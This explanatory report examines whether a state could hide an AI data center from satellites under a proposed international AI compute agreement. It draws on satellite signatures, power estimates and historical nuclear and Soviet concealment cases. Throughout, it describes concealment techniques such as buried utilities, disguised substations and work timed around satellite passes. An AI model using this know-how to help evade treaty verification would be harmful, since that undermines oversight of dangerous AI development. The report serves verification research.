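# Hiding AI data centers from satellites: camouflage, underground sites and repurposed buildings

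## What would a state have to hide, and what do satellites normally see?

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialized chips that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips working together, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that machinery has to carry outside. Large data centers are therefore conspicuous industrial sites. Researchers who want to limit AI development have proposed international agreements to control this hardware, but a party to such an agreement could declare most of its facilities and hide one, which is an old problem in arms control. No such agreement is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and concede that the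 political will for it does not yet exist.

The United States and China would lead the draft agreement. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in training) and place runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. Owners would have to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

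A cheater needs a large site only if the compute limit is loose. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in 1.2 days, and that even 100 would reach it in 117 days. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and lists two with a strict limit of 10^27 FLOP. At the same assumed speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to reach that limit, and 100,000 would need almost four months.

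Overhead detection, which means finding or identifying a site from satellites or aircraft, is one of several ways to catch a hidden facility. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists it with whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence as "national technical means", the methods a country can use without the suspect's consent. It usually yields a suspicion, and under the draft treaty a party with a suspicion asks for clarification, which is due within five days. The party may then request a challenge inspection, a visit to the suspect site.

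Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than depend on satellites, because covert data centers may be hard to detect and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this only catches new chips, so someone still has to locate the ones a state already owned when it joined the agreement.

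### Three aims that the word "concealment" covers

Concealment is any measure that hides a site or its purpose. States use it for different aims, and a measure that serves one may do nothing for another.

A state may want its site to go unnoticed, so that analysts have no reason to look at it. It may instead accept that analysts will see the site but want them to mistake it for something else. The state can mislead them through camouflage, which makes a site blend into its surroundings or resemble another kind of facility, or through deception, which supplies false evidence such as a decoy or a cover story. Or the state may expect analysts to recognize the site and only want the chips to survive an attack.

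Even when nobody is hiding anything, analysts can spot a building in satellite images without being able to tell whether it is a data center. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maps large AI data centers, describes a typical case in its *Methodology*. After a newspaper reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of Madison County and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that might have been data centers. They could confirm it only by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana that they had identified earlier. A state that builds to an unfamiliar design denies analysts that comparison, even if the site is in plain view.

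Protection matters because the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let parties sabotage, seize or destroy hardware as a last resort when there is credible evidence of a forbidden project. A hall deep in rock might withstand some of these actions even if every intelligence service knew its location, so being underground does not by itself make it hidden.

### The parts that show from above

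The data hall itself is the least distinctive part of the site. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes it as a big building with a flat or gently sloped roof, often white, which also describes many warehouses. The two differ around the edges, where a warehouse has trucks and loading areas and a data hall has machinery.

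Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories. The observable traces that distinguish one kind of facility from others are called its signature.

The two common types of cooling equipment are cooling towers, which appear as blocks with a few large fan openings, each several feet across, and air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes with many small fans on top. The chillers at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in regular rows along the hall. They look like shipping containers, and analysts tell them from chillers by their lack of fans. The substation lowers grid power to a usable voltage. In the United States it is normally an open grey lot with transformers and steel frames, but in China and the United Arab Emirates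 operators often put it inside a building. Some sites also burn gas in their own turbines, which have tall exhaust stacks.

Counting this equipment can contradict what an owner has told the authorities. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis. Photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 in the spring of 2025, and xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines after public complaints, according to FAS.

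None of these features has to be visible at an AI data center. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, the power plant may be miles away, and a substation next door may serve a different factory. Amazon has no reason to hide its data centers, but its standard design lacks the best signature, obvious outdoor fans, and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips pack more power into the same floor space.

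### What each kind of satellite records

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. In free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, each pixel is ten meters across, which is enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Identifying substations and cooling towers takes pixels of about 50 centimeters, according to FAS, and the small fans on a chiller become distinct only below about 30 centimeters.

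Thermal satellites measure the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which analysts use to estimate their temperature. Landsat-8, a widely used public satellite, has thermal pixels 100 meters across, larger than many buildings. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, resolves 3.5 meters by day or night, but resolution alone doesn't determine how much it would reveal about a site with disguised cooling.

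Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Analysts already use it to classify ships and follow activity in shipyards, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). When looking for hidden data centers, they would use it mostly to follow construction when the weather blocks the view of optical satellites.

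An analyst cannot use these kinds of satellites to count chips under a finished roof. Before the roof goes on, optical images sometimes show the foundations clearly enough for an analyst to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

Cost also limits how much area outsiders can search. Commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so a single pass over a country the size of China would cost more than $140 million even at the lowest price. Intelligence agencies have their own satellites and larger budgets, but private researchers almost always need a hint about where to look.

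### How much power a given amount of computing needs

Two sizes, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, recur in discussions of hidden facilities. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts (MW) at the chips alone. Teague and colleagues estimate about 150 MW after adding the rest of the servers and the network switches. A rough check gives a similar result. Where Epoch AI has no Nvidia data sheet, it multiplies chip power by 1.74 to allow for servers and network, which would give 122 MW for 100,000 H100s. Cooling and other overheads of 9 percent (Google's average in 2025) to 20 percent raise this to 133–146 MW.

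This report therefore assumes that 100,000 H100-equivalents need 130 to 150 MW and 10,000 need 10 to 15 MW. The round figure of 10 MW comes from Koopmanschap and Barten and works out to one kilowatt per chip, which is somewhat low for a whole facility.

These figures hold for actual H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's estimates show this for the largest sites on its map and for *Google Omaha*, which has several generations of Google's own chips. The last column divides one estimate by the other.

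| Site | H100-equivalents | Power of computing equipment | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 1.27 |
| Google Omaha, Nebraska (September 2026) | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 0.81 |
| Google Omaha (projection for late 2028) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.44 |

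Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to the figures in the power column. If the Omaha projection holds, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents of 2028 chips would still need only 5 to 7 MW in total. A fixed amount of computing is therefore becoming easier to hide each year, even without better concealment.

The facilities a state might hide are small compared with today's largest sites. A hidden site with about 100,000 H100-equivalents would be as large as the leading data centers of mid-2024, but Colossus 2 now has eleven times that many.

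### How Epoch AI finds sites that nobody is hiding

Epoch AI's map is the best public evidence of what overhead images can show when owners don't try to hide their sites. Researchers usually learn of a site from company announcements, news, social media or other databases rather than from satellite images, though they sometimes find one while examining a neighboring site. They then buy high-resolution images and look for permits. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application often lists every generator.

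The researchers estimate a data center's power from the images. They use a statistical model, which Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, to convert the number and diameter of fans into cooling capacity. They divide that capacity by an overhead factor to get the power of the computing equipment, then estimate the amount of computing from the chips the owner was buying at the time. At one building of the Omaha site, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which the model converted to 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The water flow stated in a permit for the same building implies almost exactly the same capacity.

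Based on equipment specifications, true cooling capacity could be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice and thinks four in five of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4. Misidentifying the type of cooler causes larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which is impossible for a building of that size.

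When the map launched in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, or around 15 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing equipment. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 78 percent.

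These percentages measure how much of the world's AI computing the map had covered, and the remainder isn't hidden in any meaningful sense. Epoch AI started with the largest American sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that it has yet to add many smaller data centers. A headline such as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* makes it easy to assume the remainder is hidden, although the article quotes the 15 percent correctly.

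A state hiding a data center would publish no permits and make no announcements, and most of Epoch AI's searches start from those leads. FAS doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centers from images alone without knowing roughly where they are. The map shows that analysts can measure a site once they have found it, but it is weak evidence that they can do the harder task of finding one without leads.

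### Building the site and running it

Satellites see different things over the life of a site. Construction follows a fixed order of visible steps: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling equipment and substation. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so even someone who checks infrequently has many chances to look.

Early satellite images of Khazna's 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, did not reveal the building's purpose, but later ones allowed FAS to check a claim about its progress. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the start of the project, images already showed two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. In April 2025 the company declared the steel structures complete. An image from earlier that month showed parts of the foundations still missing, and FAS found the steelwork only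 nearing completion in August.

Once a site is running, optical images show little change apart from cars in the parking lot. But for as long as the chips work, the site still has fixed equipment outside, gives off heat and needs an electricity supply. An observer who missed the construction can still check archived images if something has drawn attention to the site.

Methods of concealment also differ in whether they better hide construction or operation. Teague and colleagues judge that data centers on the seabed would be very hard to detect in operation, but that the ships and shipyards needed to build them would reveal them. A data center inside an ordinary industrial building requires little visible construction but is probably easier to detect once it is running. If a state finishes construction before an agreement takes effect, while nobody is yet watching for it, inspectors may have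 only the operating site as evidence.

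## How were hidden nuclear sites concealed, and what exposed them?

No state has had to hide a data center from treaty inspectors, so secret nuclear plants are the closest precedent. To make a nuclear bomb, a state needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, which contains far more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

Nuclear reactors are much easier to spot from above than plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, put the smallest reactor that could support a weapons program at about 30 MW, enough to make some 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. Reactor sites look distinctive, and analysts have recognized several during construction even though the owners tried to disguise them. A centrifuge plant is small,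 looks like ordinary industry, and needs little electricity and no cooling infrastructure. A data center can have an equally plain building, but its heat makes it more like a reactor, since 20,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents would give off 30 MW.

### Iraq's electromagnetic plants

Iraq's largest hidden plants used an older method of enriching uranium, electromagnetic isotope separation. A strong magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 lands in a different place from the heavier uranium-238. The machines, called calutrons, use a lot of electricity. The United States ran them during the Second World War and abandoned them once another process worked.

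Iraq began exploring the method in 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. It developed calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research center that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected twice a year, but inspectors saw only the parts Iraq had declared. A Yugoslav firm then built an industrial plant at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and Iraq reused the plans for a twin at Ash Sharqat, farther north. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, reports that Tarmiya cost an estimated $2–3 billion. If all 70 of its main calutrons had worked as designed, the plant could have made enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

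Tarmiya's electricity supply makes it a useful comparison for a data center. The main hall measured about 80 by 120 meters, and the two buildings beside it held about 130 one-megawatt transformers, fed by a 175 MW substation on the site. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need somewhat less than 175 MW.

Iraq buried the power line connecting Tarmiya to the grid, so analysts had no row of pylons to follow. The 30-kilovolt line came from a major substation that Davis and Kay place several kilometers away. Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, gives about 1.5 kilometers for the buried stretch. According to FAS, the site had no visible electrical capacity at all, which is hard to reconcile with the substation that Davis and Kay describe.

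Other measures removed the usual signs of a secret site. Tarmiya stood in a large grove of date palms, which blocked the view from the ground. It had no military defenses or rows of fences because the whole surrounding area was closed to outsiders. Filters cleaned the chemical buildings' exhaust air to keep traces of uranium from escaping. The cover story was that Tarmiya made electrical transformers.

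Iraq also disguised its purchases. According to Davis and Kay, its state electricity company ordered the huge iron cores for the magnets from a European foundry in a crude shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi workshops did the final machining. ExportControls.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* lists further orders for rough parts from Polish and Chinese firms, and notes that Iraq built its own power supplies partly because it feared exposure. None of the materials or components for calutrons were under export control. Purchases of advanced AI chips are harder to disguise this way, because the chips come as finished products.

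Tarmiya's exposure began by accident during the Gulf War in early 1991. Analysts had listed the site as a possible centrifuge or missile plant when a US aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at its largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The coalition concluded that the site was important and destroyed it in large air raids, along with Ash Sharqat, which had identical buildings. *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination During the Persian Gulf War* confirms that Ash Sharqat was still under construction and held no nuclear material. Reusing the plans saved Iraq design work, but it gave anyone who suspected one site reason to suspect the other.

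The bombing destroyed the plants before anyone outside Iraq had worked out what they were for. UN inspectors first visited Tarmiya in May 1991. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that they noticed a very large electrical load and many identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted a transformer factory. While they were in the country, an Iraqi defected who said he had been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic enrichment project. Just after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up and removing large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the American wartime program then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya and helped identify the buildings.

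The discs were magnets, and the next inspection team spent late June looking for them. On June 28 the team arrived unannounced at a military camp near Fallujah. Guards refused them entry, but some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about a hundred trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the camp and, while Iraqi security men fired at them, photographed the magnets on the trucks. Iraq declared its enrichment programs on July 7.

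A program with an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers had therefore stayed hidden for about nine years. Only eight of Tarmiya's 70 calutrons were working when the war began, so the case doesn't show that a state could hide a 150 MW facility running at full power for that long. Analysts had also ruled out the method in advance. Davis and Kay call this a major intelligence error, and say that some experts still found it hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover the program. Analysts searching for a hidden data center would at least know what kind of equipment to look for.

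### Natanz and Fordow

Iran hid its first large centrifuge plant beneath open desert near Natanz. Pabian reports that the cover story was a project to stop the desert from spreading. Iran buried the utility connections and put the substation inside a building that looked like an ordinary workshop. The only vehicle entrance to the underground part was disguised as a warehouse.

The site stayed secret for roughly two years of construction. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named it at a press conference in Washington. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, published commercial satellite images and concluded that Iran was building a centrifuge plant. Crews were still working on the large halls in an open pit, which they later covered with earth. Inspectors entered the site in February 2003,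 and that June the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to report material, facilities and activities.

Anyone with a suitable satellite could have photographed the pit before the exiles spoke, and some intelligence services probably had. From the press conference, outside analysts learned which building site in a very large country to buy images of. They found it before it was finished, when the halls were still easy to see and measure. A year or two later, they would have seen a field with a few ordinary buildings on it.

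Iran built its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. It used a military base so that fences and guards would suggest only a conventional military purpose. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services had been following the site. US officials said this had gone on for several years, but they have not published what first drew their attention, so the discovery cannot be credited to either imagery or human sources.

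Imagery did help test Iran's account of when the project began. Inspectors visited in October 2009 and learned that the plant was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran dated the project to the second half of 2007, but archived commercial images bought by the IAEA indicated construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and on June 22 US aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz. Inspectors had been visiting both plants for years, so they were no longer secret and only their depth protected them. Satellite images showed the holes where the bombs had entered the ridge above Fordow, but not the condition of the halls below. The images also could not show where Iran kept its roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which inspectors could no longer check.

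The tunnels near Natanz pose a similar problem. In 2020, after an explosion wrecked a workshop for assembling centrifuges, Iran said it would build a replacement in the mountains nearby. Satellite images have since shown crews tunneling into what analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, about two kilometers from the enrichment plant. The June 2025 strikes did not hit the mountain, and images from the following months showed construction continuing. In February 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security reported that trucks and cement mixers were at work and that Iran was strengthening two tunnel entrances.

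These images show where the tunnels are and that Iran was still investing in them. The amount of spoil, the rock removed from the tunnels, gives a rough idea of how much space there could be inside. But the images do not show whether that space holds the workshop Iran announced, a new enrichment plant, stored uranium or nothing yet. Stronger entrances would make sense in any of these cases. No inspectors had been inside when the February images appeared.

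### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Syria hid a reactor, which Glaser and Niemeyer consider the easier kind of plant to recognize. It built the reactor near the Euphrates in its thinly populated east, allegedly with North Korean help. According to Pabian, most of the reactor sat below ground level, where the terrain blocked the view from the surroundings. A false outer structure hid the part that stuck out and made it resemble the old Byzantine fortresses along that stretch of the river. Syria also buried the utilities and kept visible security to a minimum.

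A reactor must shed its heat, and a cooling tower would have given Syria's away. Syria instead used river water, carried through buried pipes. This left a pumping station visible on the bank of the Euphrates, but it was far less conspicuous than a cooling tower. The IAEA later judged that the pumps had enough capacity for a reactor of the alleged size. Syria said they served a water treatment plant.

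Construction began around late July 2001, and the site stayed out of public view until Israeli aircraft destroyed it on September 6, 2007. American intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 how they had identified it. They had received reports that North Korea and Syria were cooperating on nuclear work, but did not know where. When later information pointed to eastern Syria, they searched satellite images and found a large, unexplained building whose exterior did not reveal its purpose. In 2007 they obtained photographs taken on the ground, some from inside the building, which showed parts of a reactor similar to the one at Yongbyon in North Korea.

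Analysts had found the building about two years before they could say with confidence what it was. The false walls delayed identification, but they might have failed to hide the reactor once it started up and began releasing heat into the river, which it had not yet done. In 2011, after inspections and years of argument with Syria, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

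Pabian points out that the public could date the start of construction only by using free, very low-resolution images, with pixels 80 to 250 meters across. These images were much too coarse to reveal a reactor, but they could show when land clearing began. Analysts look for the last image in which the ground is still empty, and Pabian calls its date a negation date.

### Krasnoyarsk-26

At Krasnoyarsk-26, now called Zheleznogorsk, the Soviet Union put three plutonium reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River in Siberia. Work began in 1950 and the first reactor started in 1958. The authorities left the town off public maps and called it by a postal code.

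American intelligence still found the complex. According to a CIA journal article that Pabian quotes, by 1965 the United States had used overhead images to identify every Soviet center for producing plutonium or enriched uranium, but it had few reliable sources on the ground and could not follow important developments inside the nuclear complex. The mountain therefore hid details of the work and would have protected the reactors in a war, but it did not hide the site's existence or general purpose.

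The reactors also had to release their heat outside the mountain. Until they closed in 1992, the first two drew water from the Yenisei, passed it through their cores and returned it to the river warm and slightly radioactive. Researchers have found radioactive material from the complex in river sediments hundreds of kilometers downstream. The discharge may not have first exposed the site, but it was detectable outside the mountain for as long as the two reactors ran.

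China relied on cloud cover as well as underground construction. Most of its second generation of nuclear weapons plants stood in or near the Sichuan basin, where low cloud usually blocks the view from above. It also began an underground plutonium complex similar to the Soviet one but never finished it. Cloud now provides much less concealment because radar satellites can image the ground through it.

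### Activity timed around satellites

India hid the preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests by working mostly at night and returning equipment to its usual place before satellites passed over. It did this because American satellites had spotted preparations in 1995 and the United States had pressed it to stop. The tests on May 11 and 13 surprised American intelligence. This method suits work that crews can interrupt and clear away, but they can't clear away a building's permanent cooling equipment.

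### False alarms

In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or plutonium plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Thousands of workers were digging there, not far from the known reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, then in March 1999 agreed to one while it was receiving large amounts of American food aid.

American inspectors went in that May and found a large set of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department reported the following month that the site held no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that the tunnels were unsuitable for a reactor like the one at Yongbyon. It added that substantial changes could still make the space usable for such purposes. Inspectors returned in 2000 and found the tunnels much as before. They never established what North Korea had intended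 the tunnels for.

North Korea could have removed equipment in the nine months between the first press reports and the first visit, but it could hardly have changed the shape of the tunnels, so the negative finding is fairly convincing. The main visible evidence in this case was digging, which shows only that someone wants space underground. A challenge inspection took months to negotiate, but within a few days it settled a question that more images could not have settled.

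Human sources cause false alarms too. In 2015 the group that had exposed Natanz claimed that Iran had another underground enrichment plant, in northeastern Tehran. Pabian recounts how researchers discredited the claim. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, found the GPS track of a European technician who had visited the site. Lewis emailed the technician and concluded that the site most likely made security badges. A blogger then discovered that a photograph supposedly taken inside the plant was cropped from a company brochure. The same group had been right about Natanz, a major site, thirteen years earlier, so researchers could not judge the new claim by the group's record or motives alone.

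Some innocent buildings resemble nuclear sites. Near Shiraz in Iran, a large circular foundation looked much like an early stage of the reactor at Arak, but photographs on social media showed that it belonged to a 30-story hotel. In Syria, analysts investigated a suspected centrifuge plant that turned out to be a cotton-spinning factory. Public information cleared up both mistakes. A secretive state could cause many more by publishing less about its ordinary factories.

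The most damaging false alarm also involved Iraq. David Kay, one of the inspectors who had exposed Tarmiya, told the Senate that after UN inspectors left in 1998, American analysts depended on foreign intelligence services, satellite images and intercepted communications (Arms Control Association, *Kay Revives Fracas Over U.S. Intelligence on Iraq*). The analysts also remembered how badly they had underestimated Iraq before 1991.

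The Department of Defense's *DoD Briefing on Iraqi Denial and Deception* (2002) shows their suspicion. The briefer presented satellite images of a chemical plant that Iraq had built on the site of Ash Sharqat. He pointed out its high wall and guarded roads, and cited a British report that its nitric acid could be used to purify uranium. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, judged that Iraq had done no work on nuclear weapons design since 1991. Analysts who expected skilled concealment had treated the lack of clear evidence as a sign that it was working. Any country caught with one hidden data center would probably face the same suspicion for years.

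### What gave the first cue

The table leaves out India, where the test site was already known and the question was when a test would happen. The second column gives the time from the start of each project to its public exposure, except for Krasnoyarsk-26, where it gives the time until American intelligence identified the site.

| Site | Time hidden | First known cue to its purpose | What imagery contributed |
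|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat | About nine years for the whole program | Defector and inspectors on the ground | Showed crews removing equipment, but not the purpose |
| Natanz | About two years | Exiled opposition group | Confirmed the site and helped to identify it |
| Fordow | At least three years | Not published | Dated the construction |
| Al Kibar | About six years | Reports of North Korean help, then photographs from the ground | Found the building, but could not identify it |
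| Krasnoyarsk-26 | At most 15 years | Overhead images, possibly with other sources | Identified the site, but showed little of its interior |
| Kumchang-ri | False alarm | Digging, with other intelligence | Raised a suspicion that a visit did not confirm |

People or their photographs gave the decisive cue to three of the projects in the table's first four rows, and the cue to the other, Fordow, is unknown. Procurement was not the publicly known first cue to any of the four, although Iraq worried about it. Imagery was the leading cue at Krasnoyarsk-26, which was enormous, and at Kumchang-ri, where it was misleading.

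This pattern reflects how people searched as well as what satellites can do. Pabian reports that the IAEA is not supposed to search whole countries for undeclared sites and may use images only when other information points to a place, so its first cue will nearly always come from elsewhere. Computers can now scan far more images than people can, so images may provide the first cue more often. But Glaser and Niemeyer, writing about warhead storage sites, warn that such software needs many examples to learn from. Few of those sites exist, whereas data centers are much more common, so the shortage of examples would be less severe. Most of the examples, though, would be data centers that nobody had tried to disguise.

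The table leaves out sites that nobody ever found, which limits what it can show about how often concealment fails. At the Pentagon briefing, the speaker quoted an arms control specialist, probably Amrom Katz, as saying, "We have never found anything that our enemies have successfully concealed." Pabian writes that efforts to hide from satellites are rarely completely successful, but he could only count the efforts that somebody had discovered. The table's five real cases are equally consistent with a detection rate of 100 percent, if no other sites existed, and 50 percent, if five more remain secret.

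The missing sites could also distort the pattern of cues. Programs with defectors or active exiles are more likely to enter the record, so the table may overstate how often secrets leak. An intelligence service that finds a site with its own satellites also has reason to keep quiet about it, which would make imagery seem less effective than it is.

States that give up a program and talk about it offer a partial check. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them. It had made them in a building called Circle, which Pabian says stood inside a test track for military vehicles. The public learned the building's purpose only after the program had ended.

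## What did Soviet deception and concealed missile sites show?

Iraq, Iran and Syria hid a handful of nuclear plants between them, while the Soviet armed forces had a written doctrine for concealment, trained officers in it and applied it to everything from rifle platoons to intercontinental missiles. The Soviet wartime record shows how well concealment worked for moving armies. Secret articles that the CIA later obtained show what Soviet officers expected it to do for fixed sites, which are more like data centers.

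The Russian term *maskirovka* is often translated into English as "camouflage", but Beaumont (1982), in *Maskirovka*, a study for the Pentagon, points out that it also covers deception. *Camouflage* (Matsulenko, Beketov and colleagues, 1989), a US Air Force translation of Soviet texts from 1975 and 1976, describes its aims as hiding troops and military sites from reconnaissance and deceiving the enemy about their location, strength and intentions. Maskirovka can range in scale from a platoon's work on one hillside to a general staff's disguise of a whole campaign.

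### Four working principles

Matsulenko and colleagues require maskirovka to be active, plausible, continuous and varied. Their examples come from the Second World War.

Active deception means provoking the enemy into a useful mistake. In September 1942, a Soviet company defending a mountain pass in the Caucasus hid its trenches and dug false ones nearby. German bombers attacked the false position the next morning. German infantry then tried to cross the river below the pass, thinking the bombing had broken the defense, and met heavy fire.

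A plausible dummy stands where a real object would and shows the same activity. In the summer of 1943, Soviet engineers made nine mock anti-aircraft guns from poles and the wheels of wrecked tractors. They hid the guns badly on purpose and burned gunpowder to imitate firing. German aircraft attacked six times in one day and dropped 117 bombs.

Continuity means maintaining concealment before, during and after an operation, since materials wear out and seasons change. In 1945 the air defense army in the Soviet Far East regularly flew over its own positions to look for flaws in the camouflage.

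Variety matters in deception because an enemy learns to recognize a trick it sees several times. Beaumont describes how ship crews near besieged Leningrad sailed at irregular times, changed speed, and used white paint, smoke and dummy installations.

Most of these deceptions had to last only hours or days, and Soviet military authors had reason to prefer success stories. Beaumont also reports a failure involving a fixed target. In 1941 the authorities altered building facades and the apparent layout of streets in Moscow to mislead German pilots. The Germans were not fooled, because nobody could change the river or the basic plan of the city. Decoy fires and dummy aircraft did more to weaken the night raids.

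### What Soviet officers expected at fixed sites

In 1961 a top-secret bulletin for the Soviet missile troops carried an article by an unnamed author on hiding missile bases. Within seven months the CIA had translated it as *Some Problems of Camouflaging Primary Siting Areas of Missile Troops* (1962). The article listed the signs that would reveal a base. Photographs would show launch pads of a standard shape, a dense network of roads with wide bends and dead ends, fresh cuttings through the forest for fences and high-voltage lines, and nearby housing. Infrared sensors would detect the hot exhaust pipes of generators and boilers.

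Many of these signs come from a base's supporting infrastructure rather than from the missiles. A data center needs high-voltage power and usually has generators, though it doesn't need special roads for missile carriers.

The author claimed that covers, vegetation, paint and dummies could hide a base completely if used thoroughly. He conceded that paint alone could help but not fully hide a base, and that construction took the most work to conceal. Builders clear the ground and bring in machinery, materials and workers, so he wanted overhead covers in place before they started. The covers would add cost and time to every base.

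The Soviet general Sozinov was less optimistic in a 1966 article, which the CIA translated as *The Concealment of Air Defense Sites from Satellite Reconnaissance* (Sozinov, 1974). He drew on experience around Moscow, where the air defense sites stayed in the same places for years. Roads were the main giveaway at all the large sites. Crews could hide short stretches of road, but attempts to hide long stretches had generally failed.

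Sozinov wanted dummy sites to confuse the overall picture where crews could not hide a site's outline. But inflatable dummies were expensive, and people on the ground might notice them in peacetime, so he proposed storing them until war threatened. He thought even repainting equipment for summer and winter was quite expensive.

He also described a warning system for satellite passes. Regional headquarters would hear of a pass up to three days ahead, and individual units at least one day ahead. When the satellite came over, crews would cover their equipment, stay out of sight and switch off any radar they did not need. Sozinov admitted that limiting radar use made units less ready to fight.

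### Cuba, 1962

The Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba the year after the missile troops' article appeared. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen, 2002) reconstructs the operation from American, Soviet and Cuban accounts. At first, only five officers on the General Staff did the military planning. A colonel wrote out the proposal by hand so that no typist would see it, and couriers carried every message about the deployment.

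The planners called the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet far north, and told the troops they were going somewhere cold. Many units packed skis and fleece-lined coats. The planners told missile engineers that they were taking missiles to an Arctic island. The delegation that proposed the plan to Fidel Castro traveled as agricultural experts and included the commander of the Soviet missile forces, under the name "Engineer Petrov". In July, 67 specialists arrived in Cuba posing as machine operators and irrigation experts. They knew nothing about these jobs, and Hansen thinks their cover would have failed if anyone had questioned them.

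Crews put tractors and trucks on the ships' decks and kept weapons below or in crates, some surrounded by metal sheets to defeat infrared photography. Captains declared false destinations and understated their cargo. The troops spent 18 to 20 days below deck, in heat that reached about 50°C, and came up only for a few minutes at night.

By late August the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had counted 57 voyages in little more than a month and knew that ships were making false declarations. Some experts guessed that the freighter Poltava might be carrying ballistic missiles because it had unusually large hatches, but they could not look into the hold to check.

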